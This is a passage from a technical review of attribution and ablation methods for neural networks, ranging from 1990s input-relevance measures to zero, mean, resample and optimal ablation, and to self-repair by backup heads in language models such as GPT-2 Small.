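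Direct logit attribution ignores this change, and the error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares the attributions of the attention heads in GPT-2 Small with their actual direct effects on 1,000 texts. On average, the attributions were off by 49% of the actual effect. They were exact in a version of the model retrained to work without normalisation. However, the error may not matter much for finding the important components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compares projections onto the output weights with measured direct effects and finds the results largely similar, with differences mainly in magnitude.

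Indirect effects are a bigger problem. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) defines a component's direct effect as the change in output when all other components keep their values, and its total effect as the change when the other components can change in response. The two can differ widely, for example because later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one (self-repair). *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examines how the large language model Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. It applied activation patching to 45 components with large direct effects and found that the top two had much smaller total effects.

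A component can also have a large total effect but little direct effect. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) compared these effects in two reward models, which score each response with a single number and help to train language models. For each of three question categories, Nadaf took one better and one worse response and ranked 64 components by attribution and again by activation patching. The rank correlation averaged −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. On a question about helpfulness, attribution gave the highest scores to the last three MLPs, with 5.6 reward units for the final one. Patching that MLP barely changed the reward, while patching the first MLP changed it by 30.3.

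There were only six comparisons, and they were not quite like for like, because Nadaf's attributions covered only the last token of the response, while the patches replaced a component's output at every token. Patching the first MLP at every token changes the input to all later layers, so a large effect is not surprising. Still, the result is a clear warning against using attributions to decide which components to remove.

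*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that researchers might project a component's output onto later components as well as onto the output tokens. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) does this. If an MLP acts mainly through a later attention head, the method multiplies the MLP's output by that head's weights and then by the output weights. Applying the output weights directly would capture only a side effect, and the paper calls the resulting interpretations "illusory". It also criticizes many studies for justifying such projections only by how plausible the results look.

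### Contributions in deeper networks

A hidden unit several layers below the output has no single output weight to multiply its activation by, so the obvious substitute is the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. In the last hidden layer, the derivative of a logit is the weight itself, so multiplying it by the activation again gives the unsigned contribution. In earlier layers, the product includes indirect paths to the output, but it is only a first-order estimate of the effect of removing the unit.

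In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) based a method called CODEC on contributions of this kind. To reduce the error from relying on one slope, they combined slopes from ten steps between a baseline image and the actual one. They applied the method mainly to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, and summed the contributions within each channel (the output of one filter across the image).

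Sanger's three-dimensional array would have been too large here, with 50 million numbers per channel for 50,000 images and 1,000 classes. Melander and colleagues therefore kept only each channel's contribution to the class with the highest score, which leaves one number per channel and image. Instead of PCA, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each image's contributions from a few recurring patterns, called modes. A mode is a group of channels that tend to drive the output together. The reconstructions accounted for about 85% of the variation. The modes cover only positive contributions, so they leave out channels that work by suppressing a class.

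Unlike Shultz and his colleagues, they tested their modes by intervention. For each class, they found the mode whose strength best matched the presence of that class in the images. They either removed the channels with the most weight in that mode or kept only those channels. For the black widow spider, they used channels from the two best-matching modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced the network's accuracy on black widows but left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise black widows and little else. The same approach worked for all dog breeds as a group.

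Across a sample of classes, modes computed from contributions identified the necessary channels better than modes computed from activations, requiring fewer deletions for the same effect. This is good evidence that contributions are the better starting point. It is weaker evidence that decomposing them into modes helps, because averaging the contributions over all images of black widows might have picked out much the same channels. The tests also don't show whether the size of a contribution is right, because they depend only on how the channels are ranked.

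The results were weaker for ViT-B, a transformer image classifier, but contributions again did better than activations. In the deeper half of the network, removing the residual-stream channels that activation modes had picked for a class harmed *other* classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels carry information about the class but work against it, which activations alone can't reveal. Removing channels from the MLPs had less effect. Even deleting a whole MLP in one layer lowered accuracy by only about 10%, because the residual stream carried the information from earlier layers past the deleted MLP.

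## Relevance of inputs: derivatives, weight products and substitution

Inputs are easier to interpret than hidden units, because each one stands for something people have measured, such as rainfall or a firm's debts. In the 1990s, researchers ranked a trained network's inputs so that they could stop collecting data it didn't need, or to learn which factors mattered in the system it modelled. They used derivatives of the output, products of weights along the paths from input to output, or the change that followed when they replaced an input with a constant. Only the last of these measures a removal effect. The three can put the same inputs in quite different orders, as a network with three inputs shows:

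h₁ = f(5x₁ + 2x₃)

h₂ = f(x₂ + 2x₃)

y = h₁ − h₂

Here f is the logistic function, the inputs are 0 or 1, and there are no biases. When x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0, the hidden activations are 0.993 and 0.731, and the output is 0.262.

### Derivatives combined over patterns

In a network with one hidden layer, the derivative of output k with respect to input i is

∂yₖ/∂xᵢ = f′ₖ Σⱼ vₖⱼ f′ⱼ wⱼᵢ

where wⱼᵢ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, vₖⱼ is the weight from there to the output, and each f′ is the slope of a unit's squashing function on the current pattern. The output of the small network is a plain difference, so its own slope is 1. On the pattern above, the derivatives are 0.03 for x₁, −0.20 for x₂ and −0.38 for x₃. Unlike skeletonization's derivative of the error, this formula contains no targets. It shows how strongly an input affects the output, but not whether it makes the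 output more accurate.

The slopes change from pattern to pattern, so a ranking for the whole training set has to combine many derivatives. Zurada (1994), in *Neural Networks Modeling for Yield Enhancement in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, included a paper with Malinowski and Cloete that describes three ways to do this. If Sₙ is the derivative on pattern n and there are N patterns, these are:

- root mean square: √(Σₙ Sₙ² / N)
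- mean absolute value: Σₙ |Sₙ| / N
- maximum: the largest Sₙ on any pattern

Squaring the derivatives or taking their absolute values stops positive and negative ones from cancelling. Taking the maximum gives a high score to an input that matters on only a few patterns, but a few noisy patterns can also make a useless input look important. To decide how many inputs to keep, Zurada, Malinowski and Cloete sorted them from highest to lowest score and divided each score by the next. They cut the list at the largest ratio if it was more than twice any other.

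They tested this on data they generated, so they knew which inputs mattered. In one test, a network had four inputs and two outputs. One output depended on the first two inputs, the other on the second and third, and neither on the fourth. Only the fourth input had low sensitivities for both outputs, and a network trained without it reached the same accuracy in fewer cycles. When they removed one of the other inputs, the mean squared error stayed at about 0.25 per pattern, far above the target of 0.001.

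A harder test used noisy data and 20 inputs, seven of which affected the outputs. All three combinations ranked the inputs in the same order, but two of the seven, designed to have a weak influence, ranked below some inputs unrelated to the outputs. With the maximum, no gap was large enough for the cutting rule to apply. *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis* (Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada, 1995) also used sensitivities to rank inputs.

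### Products of weights

Garson proposed a measure in 1991 that requires only the weights. For a single output, it is

Gᵢ = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · |wⱼᵢ| / Σₗ |wⱼₗ|

The fraction is input i's share of all the weight entering hidden unit j. Each share counts in proportion to the size of that unit's output weight. Dividing Gᵢ by the total for all inputs turns it into a percentage. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* does this when it applies the formula to a model of a chemical process. In the small network, x₁ gets 36%, x₂ 17% and x₃ 48%.

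*Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* cites Garson but uses a different formula. It multiplies by the output weight before calculating the shares, so the weight is in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. A hidden unit that barely affects the output therefore counts as much as any other.

Olden and colleagues kept the signs and left out the shares:

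Oᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ wⱼᵢ

This gives 5 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and 0 for x₃, whose two path products, 2 and −2, cancel. The measure is the derivative formula with every slope set to 1, so it equals the derivative in a network of linear units. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* notes that an input's contribution in such a network can be read directly from the model's linear coefficients. In a logistic network, the measure is proportional to the derivative when every unit's total input is close to 0, because all the slopes are about the same there.

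Garson's and Olden's measures mostly agree when the paths from an input don't oppose each other. The blog post *Day32* (2017) works through Olden's measure for a published network with three inputs and four hidden units. All twelve path products are positive, and their sums for the three inputs are 8.9, 63.3 and 19.5. Garson's formula gives 12%, 65% and 23%, which ranks the inputs in the same order. In the small network, by contrast, x₃ comes first by Garson's measure and last by Olden's.

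### Replacing an input with a constant

The direct approach is to overwrite an input on every pattern and run the network again:

Rᵢ = E(with xᵢ = c) − E(with xᵢ as recorded)

Nord and Jacobsson (1998), in *A novel method for examination of the variable contribution*, set each input to zero in turn. They compared the results with those from partial least squares, a linear statistical method, on three sets of chemical data. The two methods agreed closely on two sets and differed on the third, where the relationship was nonlinear. The agreement supports setting inputs to zero where a linear model is adequate, but the disagreement doesn't show which method's ranking was right.

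In *Variable Selection for Neural Networks*, Utans, Moody and colleagues (1995) objected to using zero as the substitute for every input. Training adjusts the biases of the hidden units to the usual level of each input, so setting an input to zero can shift those units away from their normal range even if the input's variation carries no information. They used the input's mean instead. Rescaling each input to a mean of zero before training makes the two choices the same.

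Their network predicted the change in US industrial production over the following year from 48 economic series. With only three hidden units, it had 144 input weights but just 48 inputs to test, so they could directly measure the effect of replacing each input. They ranked the inputs by Rᵢ and used estimates of the error on new data to decide how many to keep. Removing 35 inputs cut the network from 151 weights to 46 and improved its predictions on 120 months it hadn't trained on.

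An earlier experiment by the same group allows a comparison between mean substitution and Optimal Brain Damage (OBD). In *Principled Architecture Selection for Neural Networks*, Moody and Utans predicted the credit ratings of 196 firms from ten financial ratios. Mean substitution identified two inputs, with six weights between them, as the best candidates for removal. OBD, applied separately to the full network, selected nine of its 37 weights, including five of those six. Nine weights chosen at random would be expected to include only one or two of the six. Because the two methods use different calculations, this overlap suggests that both found something real about the network. Deleting everything either method selected lowered the cross-validation error, which estimates error on new firms, from 1.81 to 1.70.

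### Sensitivity is not removal

The table shows the results of all three approaches for the small network. The top three rows are for the pattern x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, and the bottom two rows cover all eight patterns.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 0.03 | −0.20 | −0.38 |
| Derivative times input | 0.03 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Actual fall in output when the input is set to zero | 0.49 | −0.23 | 0 |
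| Garson's share | 36% | 17% | 48% |
| Olden's sum | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Root mean square derivative, all patterns | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Mean size of the change from zeroing, all patterns | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

On the single pattern, x₃ has the largest derivative, but setting x₃ to zero does nothing because it is already zero. A derivative describes the effect of a small change. To estimate the effect of removing an input, we have to multiply the derivative by the size of the change, which is the input's value if the replacement is zero. For x₃ this gives 0, which is correct.

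The first-order estimate of the drop from zeroing x₁ is 0.03, but the actual drop is 0.49. The estimate is too low because the hidden unit is saturated, which also caused the error in skeletonization. The input has a value of 1 and a weight of 5, but the slope of its hidden unit is only 0.0066.

Averaged over all the patterns, the derivatives rank the inputs in the same order as the removal effects. The derivative for x₁ is large (1.25 or 0.52) only when x₁ is 0, and on those patterns setting x₁ to zero changes nothing. On the patterns where removal has an effect, the derivative is never above 0.03. The rankings agree because a squashing function that rises a long way between two points has to be steep somewhere between them, and here it is steep near 0, the value x₁ takes on the remaining patterns. If x₁ were always 1, the average derivative would not reflect the effect of removing it.

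Olden's sum gives x₃ no importance, although removing x₃ can change the output by as much as 0.38. The two paths from x₃ cancel only if both hidden units are on equally steep parts of their activation curves. Garson's measure does not account for the cancellation and ranks x₃ well above x₁.

### Comparisons of the methods

Ecologists used all these measures. In 2003, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, using the single problem of predicting the density of trout nests from stream characteristics. They preferred partial derivatives, which gave the most complete results. They found the weight method reasonable but unstable. They judged classical stepwise selection, which adds or removes inputs one at a time, to be the poorest method.

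Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, replied that nobody knew the true importance of the variables in real data, so the comparison couldn't show which method was accurate. They instead simulated data with known relationships and compared each method's ranking with the true one. Olden's sum had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking and was the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The other methods' average similarities ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Garson's measure, the most popular in ecology, did worst.

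Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticised the design of earlier comparisons and found the reverse in another simulation, where Garson's measure did better than Olden's on every sample.

Both results can be correct, because the best measure depends on the relationship between input and output. Olden's sum equals the derivative in a linear network, so it should do well when the output rises or falls steadily with each input. It can fail completely when the output first rises and then falls. For example, the network

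y = f(4x + 2) − f(4x − 2)

gives an output of 0.76 at x = 0 and almost 0 at x = 2 or x = −2. The output depends entirely on x, but Olden's sum is 4 − 4 = 0. Garson's absolute values don't cancel, so his measure would detect this input. The price is that it also credits inputs whose paths really do cancel, as x₃'s paths partly do. A simulation with mostly steady relationships will therefore tend to favour Olden's measure, and one with many humps and dips may favour Garson's.

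Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa (2000), in *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, made a broader comparison of sixteen methods on seven classification problems, such as diagnosing heart disease. They added a useless random input to each problem and averaged every method's scores over ten trained networks. They then removed inputs one at a time in the order each method gave, and trained at least ten new networks on each remaining set of inputs. They judged a method better if it reached higher accuracy, or the same accuracy with fewer inputs.

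Utans and colleagues' mean substitution came first. Another method that sets each input to a fixed value came last, so measuring an actual replacement did not guarantee a good ranking. Two methods that use only the size of the weights came second and third. The five based on output derivatives, including one by Engelbrecht and Cloete, ranked between joint fifth and joint tenth. The order varied between problems. On the heart disease data, one of the derivative methods reached 82.9% accuracy with five inputs, while mean substitution reached 76% with the same number.

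These results are about choosing inputs for a new network, so a method can score well even if it describes the original network badly.

The same experiment shows how much the derivative measures depend on the curvature of the squashing functions. When Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa trained the networks with weight decay, which keeps weights small, four of the five derivative methods gave exactly the same results on all seven problems. Small weights keep the units on the nearly straight part of their curves, so the derivatives probably varied little between patterns, and how the methods combined them no longer mattered. Weight decay tended to improve the results of the worst of the sixteen methods and worsen those of the best.

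### Unequal scales and correlated inputs

The units of measurement affect all three kinds of measure. Suppose we convert a network's temperature input from Celsius to Fahrenheit and adjust the weights and biases to keep the predictions the same. One degree Fahrenheit is a smaller step, so the derivative and Olden's sum both shrink by a factor of 1.8, and Garson's share falls too. The result of zero substitution also changes, because an input of zero now means −18 °C instead of 0 °C, but the result of mean substitution stays the same.

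Zurada's correction multiplies each derivative by the range of the input and divides it by the range of the output. This makes the derivatives comparable, but a single extreme value can widen an input's range and inflate its score. Rescaling the inputs before training is safer. Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa found that an input's range influences the final weights, and through them every measure of relevance, including substitution, so they rescaled every input to run from 0 to 1.

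Correlated inputs are harder to deal with. Suppose two inputs are always equal and a linear output depends on their weighted sum, with weights that add up to 4. Training might end with weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 6 and −2. The predictions are identical on all the data, but the derivatives, the weight products and the effects of substitution depend on which split the network happened to reach. With weights of 6 and −2, all three measures make the first input look very important and the second look as if it pushed the output the opposite way. Averaging over several networks, as Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa did, reduces the effect of chance but still can't show that either input would be enough on its own.

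Retraining the network without an input shows whether the other inputs could replace it. Romero and Sopena (2008), in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*, temporarily removed each input and retrained the network before scoring that input. They found that the improvement in selection justified the extra computing time, and remarked that hardly anyone retrained this way in practice. Like Optimal Brain Surgeon, the method does not show what the original network was using.

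When inputs are correlated, substitution can also create combinations that never occur, such as a summer month with the year's average temperature. Franceschini et al. (2019) warned that several of the methods ecologists use can give inputs values outside the range likely in the real world. Training doesn't cover such cases, so the network's errors on them may be a poor measure of the input's relevance. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, replaced each input with random values instead of a constant. This avoids choosing a single replacement value, but it breaks the correlations between inputs just as thoroughly.

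### Saliency maps for images

Researchers working on image classifiers adopted the derivative measure under the name "saliency maps", although this "saliency" is unrelated to OBD's. A gradient saliency map shows the size of the derivative of a class's score with respect to each pixel of an image. Bright areas mark pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Because the map usually covers a single image, it doesn't average over patterns to compensate for saturation, and a feature the classifier relies on heavily can appear dark. A black pixel can also be bright on the map even though setting it to zero would change nothing. Integrated gradients, a later method, reduces the saturation problem by averaging the derivatives at points between a baseline image and the actual one.

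*A scalable saliency-based Feature selection method with instance level information* (2019) again used the technique for its original purpose, selecting inputs. The method makes an overall selection and, unlike classic selection methods, also shows which inputs mattered for a particular example.

Checking these maps is difficult because we rarely know which pixels in a photograph should matter. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, pointed out that researchers had mostly judged the maps by eye, which makes it easy to see patterns that aren't there. They went back to simulated data, in which a few inputs determined the class only in combination, and added increasing numbers of random decoys. Most of the methods they tested failed even on these simple data sets. They concluded that methods based on neural networks were still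 far from reliable at finding a few relevant inputs among many irrelevant ones.

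## What removal measures: replacement values, redundancy and joint effects

Most of these estimates predict the effect of removing a part, but even an exactly measured effect depends on the value that replaces the part and on which other parts are still working. In language models, changing the replacement value can change the measured effect severalfold, and a part can be important even if removing it alone does almost nothing.

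### A unit stuck at 0.9

Suppose a hidden unit has an activation of 0.9 on every input and a weight of 2 to the next unit. The hidden unit carries no information about the input, but setting its activation to zero lowers the next unit's total input by 1.8. If that total was 1, the next unit's output falls from 0.73 to 0.31. Replacing the activation with its mean, 0.9, leaves the output unchanged.

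Both measurements are correct. Zeroing a unit measures the effect of losing its signal without adjusting the rest of the network, while replacing its output with its mean measures only the effect of the unit no longer responding to the input.

Researchers noticed the difference early on. Mozer and Smolensky pointed out that a bias could replace a constant unit, but their measure doesn't include this replacement because a closed gate sends zero. Sietsma and Dow used it for pruning. They inspected a trained network, removed any unit whose output was constant over all the training patterns, and adjusted the thresholds of the units it fed. For the unit stuck at 0.9, that means adding 1.8 to the next unit's bias. Moody and Utans applied the same idea to inputs by replacing each input with its mean.

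### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values

Interpretability researchers call this kind of overwriting ablation. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared several versions of it, which differ in the replacement value:

- *Zero ablation* uses zero.
- *Mean ablation* uses the component's average activation on the task.
- *Resample ablation* uses the component's activation on another input, chosen at random.
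- *Counterfactual ablation* uses its activation on an edited copy of the input, which keeps most of the original but lacks the information under study.
- *Optimal ablation*, their own proposal, uses whichever constant changes the model's predictions least. They find it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

A linear example shows how these choices are related. Suppose a component sends an activation a through a weight w to a linear output. Replacing a with a constant c changes the output by w(a − c), and the average square of this change is

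w² [variance of a + (mean of a − c)²]

Setting the constant to the mean makes the second term zero, so the mean is the best constant in a linear model. Zero ablation adds the square of the mean, which is the entire effect for the stuck unit. Resample ablation gives twice the variance because the original value and its replacement both vary. In a nonlinear model, the best constant may be some distance from the mean.

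Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the current input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may give later components false information or a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the component conveyed about the input, because none of their replacement values depends on it. If one of them does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. A random replacement does the average damage of many constants, so it can't do less damage than the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Li and Janson therefore consider optimal ablation the best measure of deletion.

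They compared the methods on GPT-2 Small with a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". Resampling a component that carries the name John could both delete that name and insert another. They measured how far each ablation moved the model's predictions from those of the intact model, for every attention head and MLP:

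| Ablation | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this effect (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacement with the best constant did a ninth as much damage as replacement with zero. Judging by the medians, resampling did about twice as much damage as replacement with the mean, as in the linear example.

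Optimal ablation can also understate a component's importance. The constant is trained on the task's own prompts, so it can preserve any effect that the component has equally on all of them. For example, ablating a head that makes names in general more likely might have very little effect. The same is true of mean ablation when the mean is computed on the task's prompts. Whether such a head matters depends on whether we count its constant contribution, as with the unit stuck at 0.9.

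### When the choice changes the conclusion

The replacement value is especially important when researchers ablate many components at once. They do this to test a circuit, which is a set of components and connections thought to perform a task. If the circuit does perform the task, the model should still be able to do it after they ablate everything else.

Li and Janson compared circuits found by an automatic search with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for IOI and for greater-than, a task about completing dates. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the handmade one on IOI and 42% less on greater-than. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the handmade ones had 84% to 85% less loss on IOI and 70% to 84% less on greater-than. The handmade circuits therefore look reasonably close to the best possible under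 optimal ablation, and poor under the other methods. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation, because the handmade circuits came from a thorough study of the model. But this assumes that the handmade circuits are right, which is what such a test should establish.

The replacement also mattered in a repeat of an experiment on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. The experimenter corrupts the subject of the sentence, then restores a few layers at a time to their normal activations and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. When random noise corrupted the subject, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2%, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant in place of the subject, the peak rose to 42.6%, for layers 30 to 34, and the average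 for those groups fell to 1.7%, which suggests the noise had made recall look much more spread out across layers.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) examines attention heads that emerge when developers train a model to reason. In preliminary tests, mean-ablating either a set of reasoning heads or a set of heads from the base model lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. The paper therefore switched to zero ablation, an intentionally aggressive test that turns the heads off completely. This is a reasonable test of what happens without the heads, but it can't show that the reasoning heads carry more information about the problem. Zero ablation also removes each head's average output, so any additional difference between the two groups could come from those averages.

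In other cases the choice of replacement value makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads that matter for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. This difference is smaller than the variation between samples of the test data.

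*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests when zero and mean ablation will give similar results. Across a range of grammatical tests, the drops in accuracy from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.988 in five of seven language models. The average activations in these five models were almost exactly zero, so both methods inserted nearly the same value. In GPT-2, where the averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Many of the best-known ablation experiments, including Li and Janson's on IOI, used GPT-2 models, so the replacement value may matter less in other models than those experiments suggest.

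A replacement can also have very different effects on different prompts. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help four language models judge whether a statement is true. They paired each true statement with a false one that was otherwise identical. They then placed every possible replacement value v on a scale:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. The current activation is at +1, the partner's is at −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither answer, is at 0.

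Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On a scale where a statement's own activation is +1 and the other statement's is −1, zero activation lies at −2 for the true statement and +2 for the false one. Zeroing the neuron on the true statement therefore produces a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement does, and zeroing it on the false statement doubles the existing signal. Zero ablation would make the model look worse on true statements and better on false ones, without removing the signal from either. Mean ablation gives a value near 0 on average, but if a pair's activations are close together, even a small distance from their midpoint is large on this scale.

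Finally, an experimenter can remove the wrong thing. The heads in an attention layer share output weights, which mix their signals. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares zeroing a head before this mixing with zeroing a set of output channels after it. The second method is a natural way to program the removal, but it doesn't isolate the head. On a copying task, the two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads didn't overlap.

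### Duplicates and backups

Even with a good replacement value, removing one part at a time can miss parts that the network needs. Suppose two hidden units always have the same activation, either 0 or 1, and each has a weight of 10 to a logistic output unit with a bias of −5. When both are on, the output unit's total input is 15 and its activation is practically 1. Removing either unit alone lowers the total to 5 but the activation only to 0.993, so each unit looks dispensable. Removing both lowers the total to −5 and the activation to 0.007.

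Mozer and Smolensky were surprised by how easily their networks survived a removal without retraining, because conventional wisdom was that a network with too many hidden units would use them all to memorise the training set. They took the result as a sign that the network was not spreading its solution across all its hidden units. It could also mean that some units had duplicates, since removing one unit doesn't show whether it was idle or duplicated. Sietsma and Dow looked for duplicates directly by comparing the units' outputs over the training patterns. They merged units that always responded alike and added up their outgoing weights.

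Language models also have backups that do little until another component fails. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads known as name movers help write the correct name in the IOI task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three and found that the margin, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been limiting the damage.

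*The Hydra Effect* reports similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. In the examples it shows, removing a whole attention layer makes a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally push down the most likely token, also push it down less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model had been trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training and that some researchers had suspected of teaching models to keep backups.

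Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads and tested the models on general text instead of one task. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but its size varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit.

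Some self-repair doesn't involve a backup at all. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the final rescaling amplifies whatever remains. If the stream's size is S before the removal and S′ after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

For example, suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets nearly 40% of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair.

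The measured effect of removal depends on the replacement value. For one head, on the tokens where it contributed most, the residual stream shrank 91% of the time with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the rest of self-repair isn't really a response to damage. In each of their four models, one or two core neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect that separates true from false. Many later neurons push against this signal all the time, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition to it. They varied the strength of the signal along their λ scale and measured how much each later neuron supported the model's answer. Between +1 and −1, this support roughly followed a straight line:

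support = own + γλ

A negative γ means that the neuron opposes the core signal. Of 81 later neurons and similar components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the support at three signal strengths predicted it well at two others, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. If a backup switched on only after a failure, its support would stay flat and then jump.

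This is good evidence against a switch, but only for one task with one-word answers. For the IOI circuit, Ahmad and colleagues report that seven of the ten heads they could test also followed the line, all with negative slopes. Gong and colleagues describe the backups in that circuit as dormant, but by their figures these heads contributed 0.57 before any removal.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The results probably differ because inserting an activation from unrelated text often shrinks the residual stream, while exchanging activations between two nearly identical statements may not.

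### Why single effects do not add up

Changing the bias in the duplicate-unit example from −5 to −15 makes the single effects overstate the joint effect instead of understating it. The output is 0.993 when both units are on and close to zero when either is missing. Removing either unit lowers it by 0.987, and removing both lowers it by 0.993, so the single effects add up to about twice the joint effect. With a bias of −5, they added up to only 0.013, while the joint effect was also 0.993.

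For any two parts A and B, we can write

effect(A and B) = effect(A) + effect(B) + interaction(A, B)

The interaction between two units is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. It is +0.98 when either unit is enough for the network and −0.98 when the network needs both. Three parts have three pairwise interactions and one that involves all three.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved the general version for components of a language model. The joint effect is the sum of the single effects plus one interaction for every group of two or more components. Even a single effect contains an interaction between the component and the signals that bypass it through the residual stream. If the input changes the component's output by δ_M and the bypassing signals by δ_B, this interaction is

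δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the Hessian of the output score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the range of the change. It depends on the same kind of second derivatives that OBD ignored between weights, and that made deleting both weights in the earlier two-weight example cost more than their saliencies predicted. The interaction disappears if the later layers are linear over that range. Otherwise, it tends to grow as the two changes get larger.

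Interactions can make removing a component from a working model give a different result from restoring it in a model where everything else is disrupted. With a bias of −5, removing one duplicate does almost nothing, but restoring one when both are missing brings back nearly the whole output. With a bias of −15, removing one causes the full loss, and restoring one does nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 Small's attention heads both ways, taking replacement values from contrasting prompts. The rank correlation was 0.996 on a test of subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differed by a single word. On a version of IOI with larger differences between the prompts, it was 0.51, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15.

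Removing more components can even do less damage. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, 26 of which belong to the IOI circuit. Removing those 26 lowered the margin by about 4.7, but removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads after the circuit was gone therefore raised the margin by about 1.

Measuring every interaction is infeasible. The 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups. When the parts are neurons, even testing pairs takes too long. Zhang, Zheng and Wang needed one to two minutes per prompt to test the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B one at a time. At that speed, testing every pair in the layer would take about five to ten days per prompt.

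Gong and colleagues reduce the work by starting from a group of components already known to be important. They measure the effect of removing every other component twice, with and without the group in place, and rank the components by how much the effect grows when the group is removed. This change includes all the interactions between the component and the group, so they don't have to measure each one separately. For the 141 heads other than the name movers, the method takes 284 evaluations.

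The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure was 60% for single removals and 67% for the best score calculated from the intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, derivative and single removal effect as a useless component, so no score based on these can distinguish the two, however accurately it estimates the effect of single removals.

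But their method requires the experimenter to know the important group in advance, and it did less well in twelve other tests involving four mechanisms. The scores agreed with measured repair in eleven of those tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

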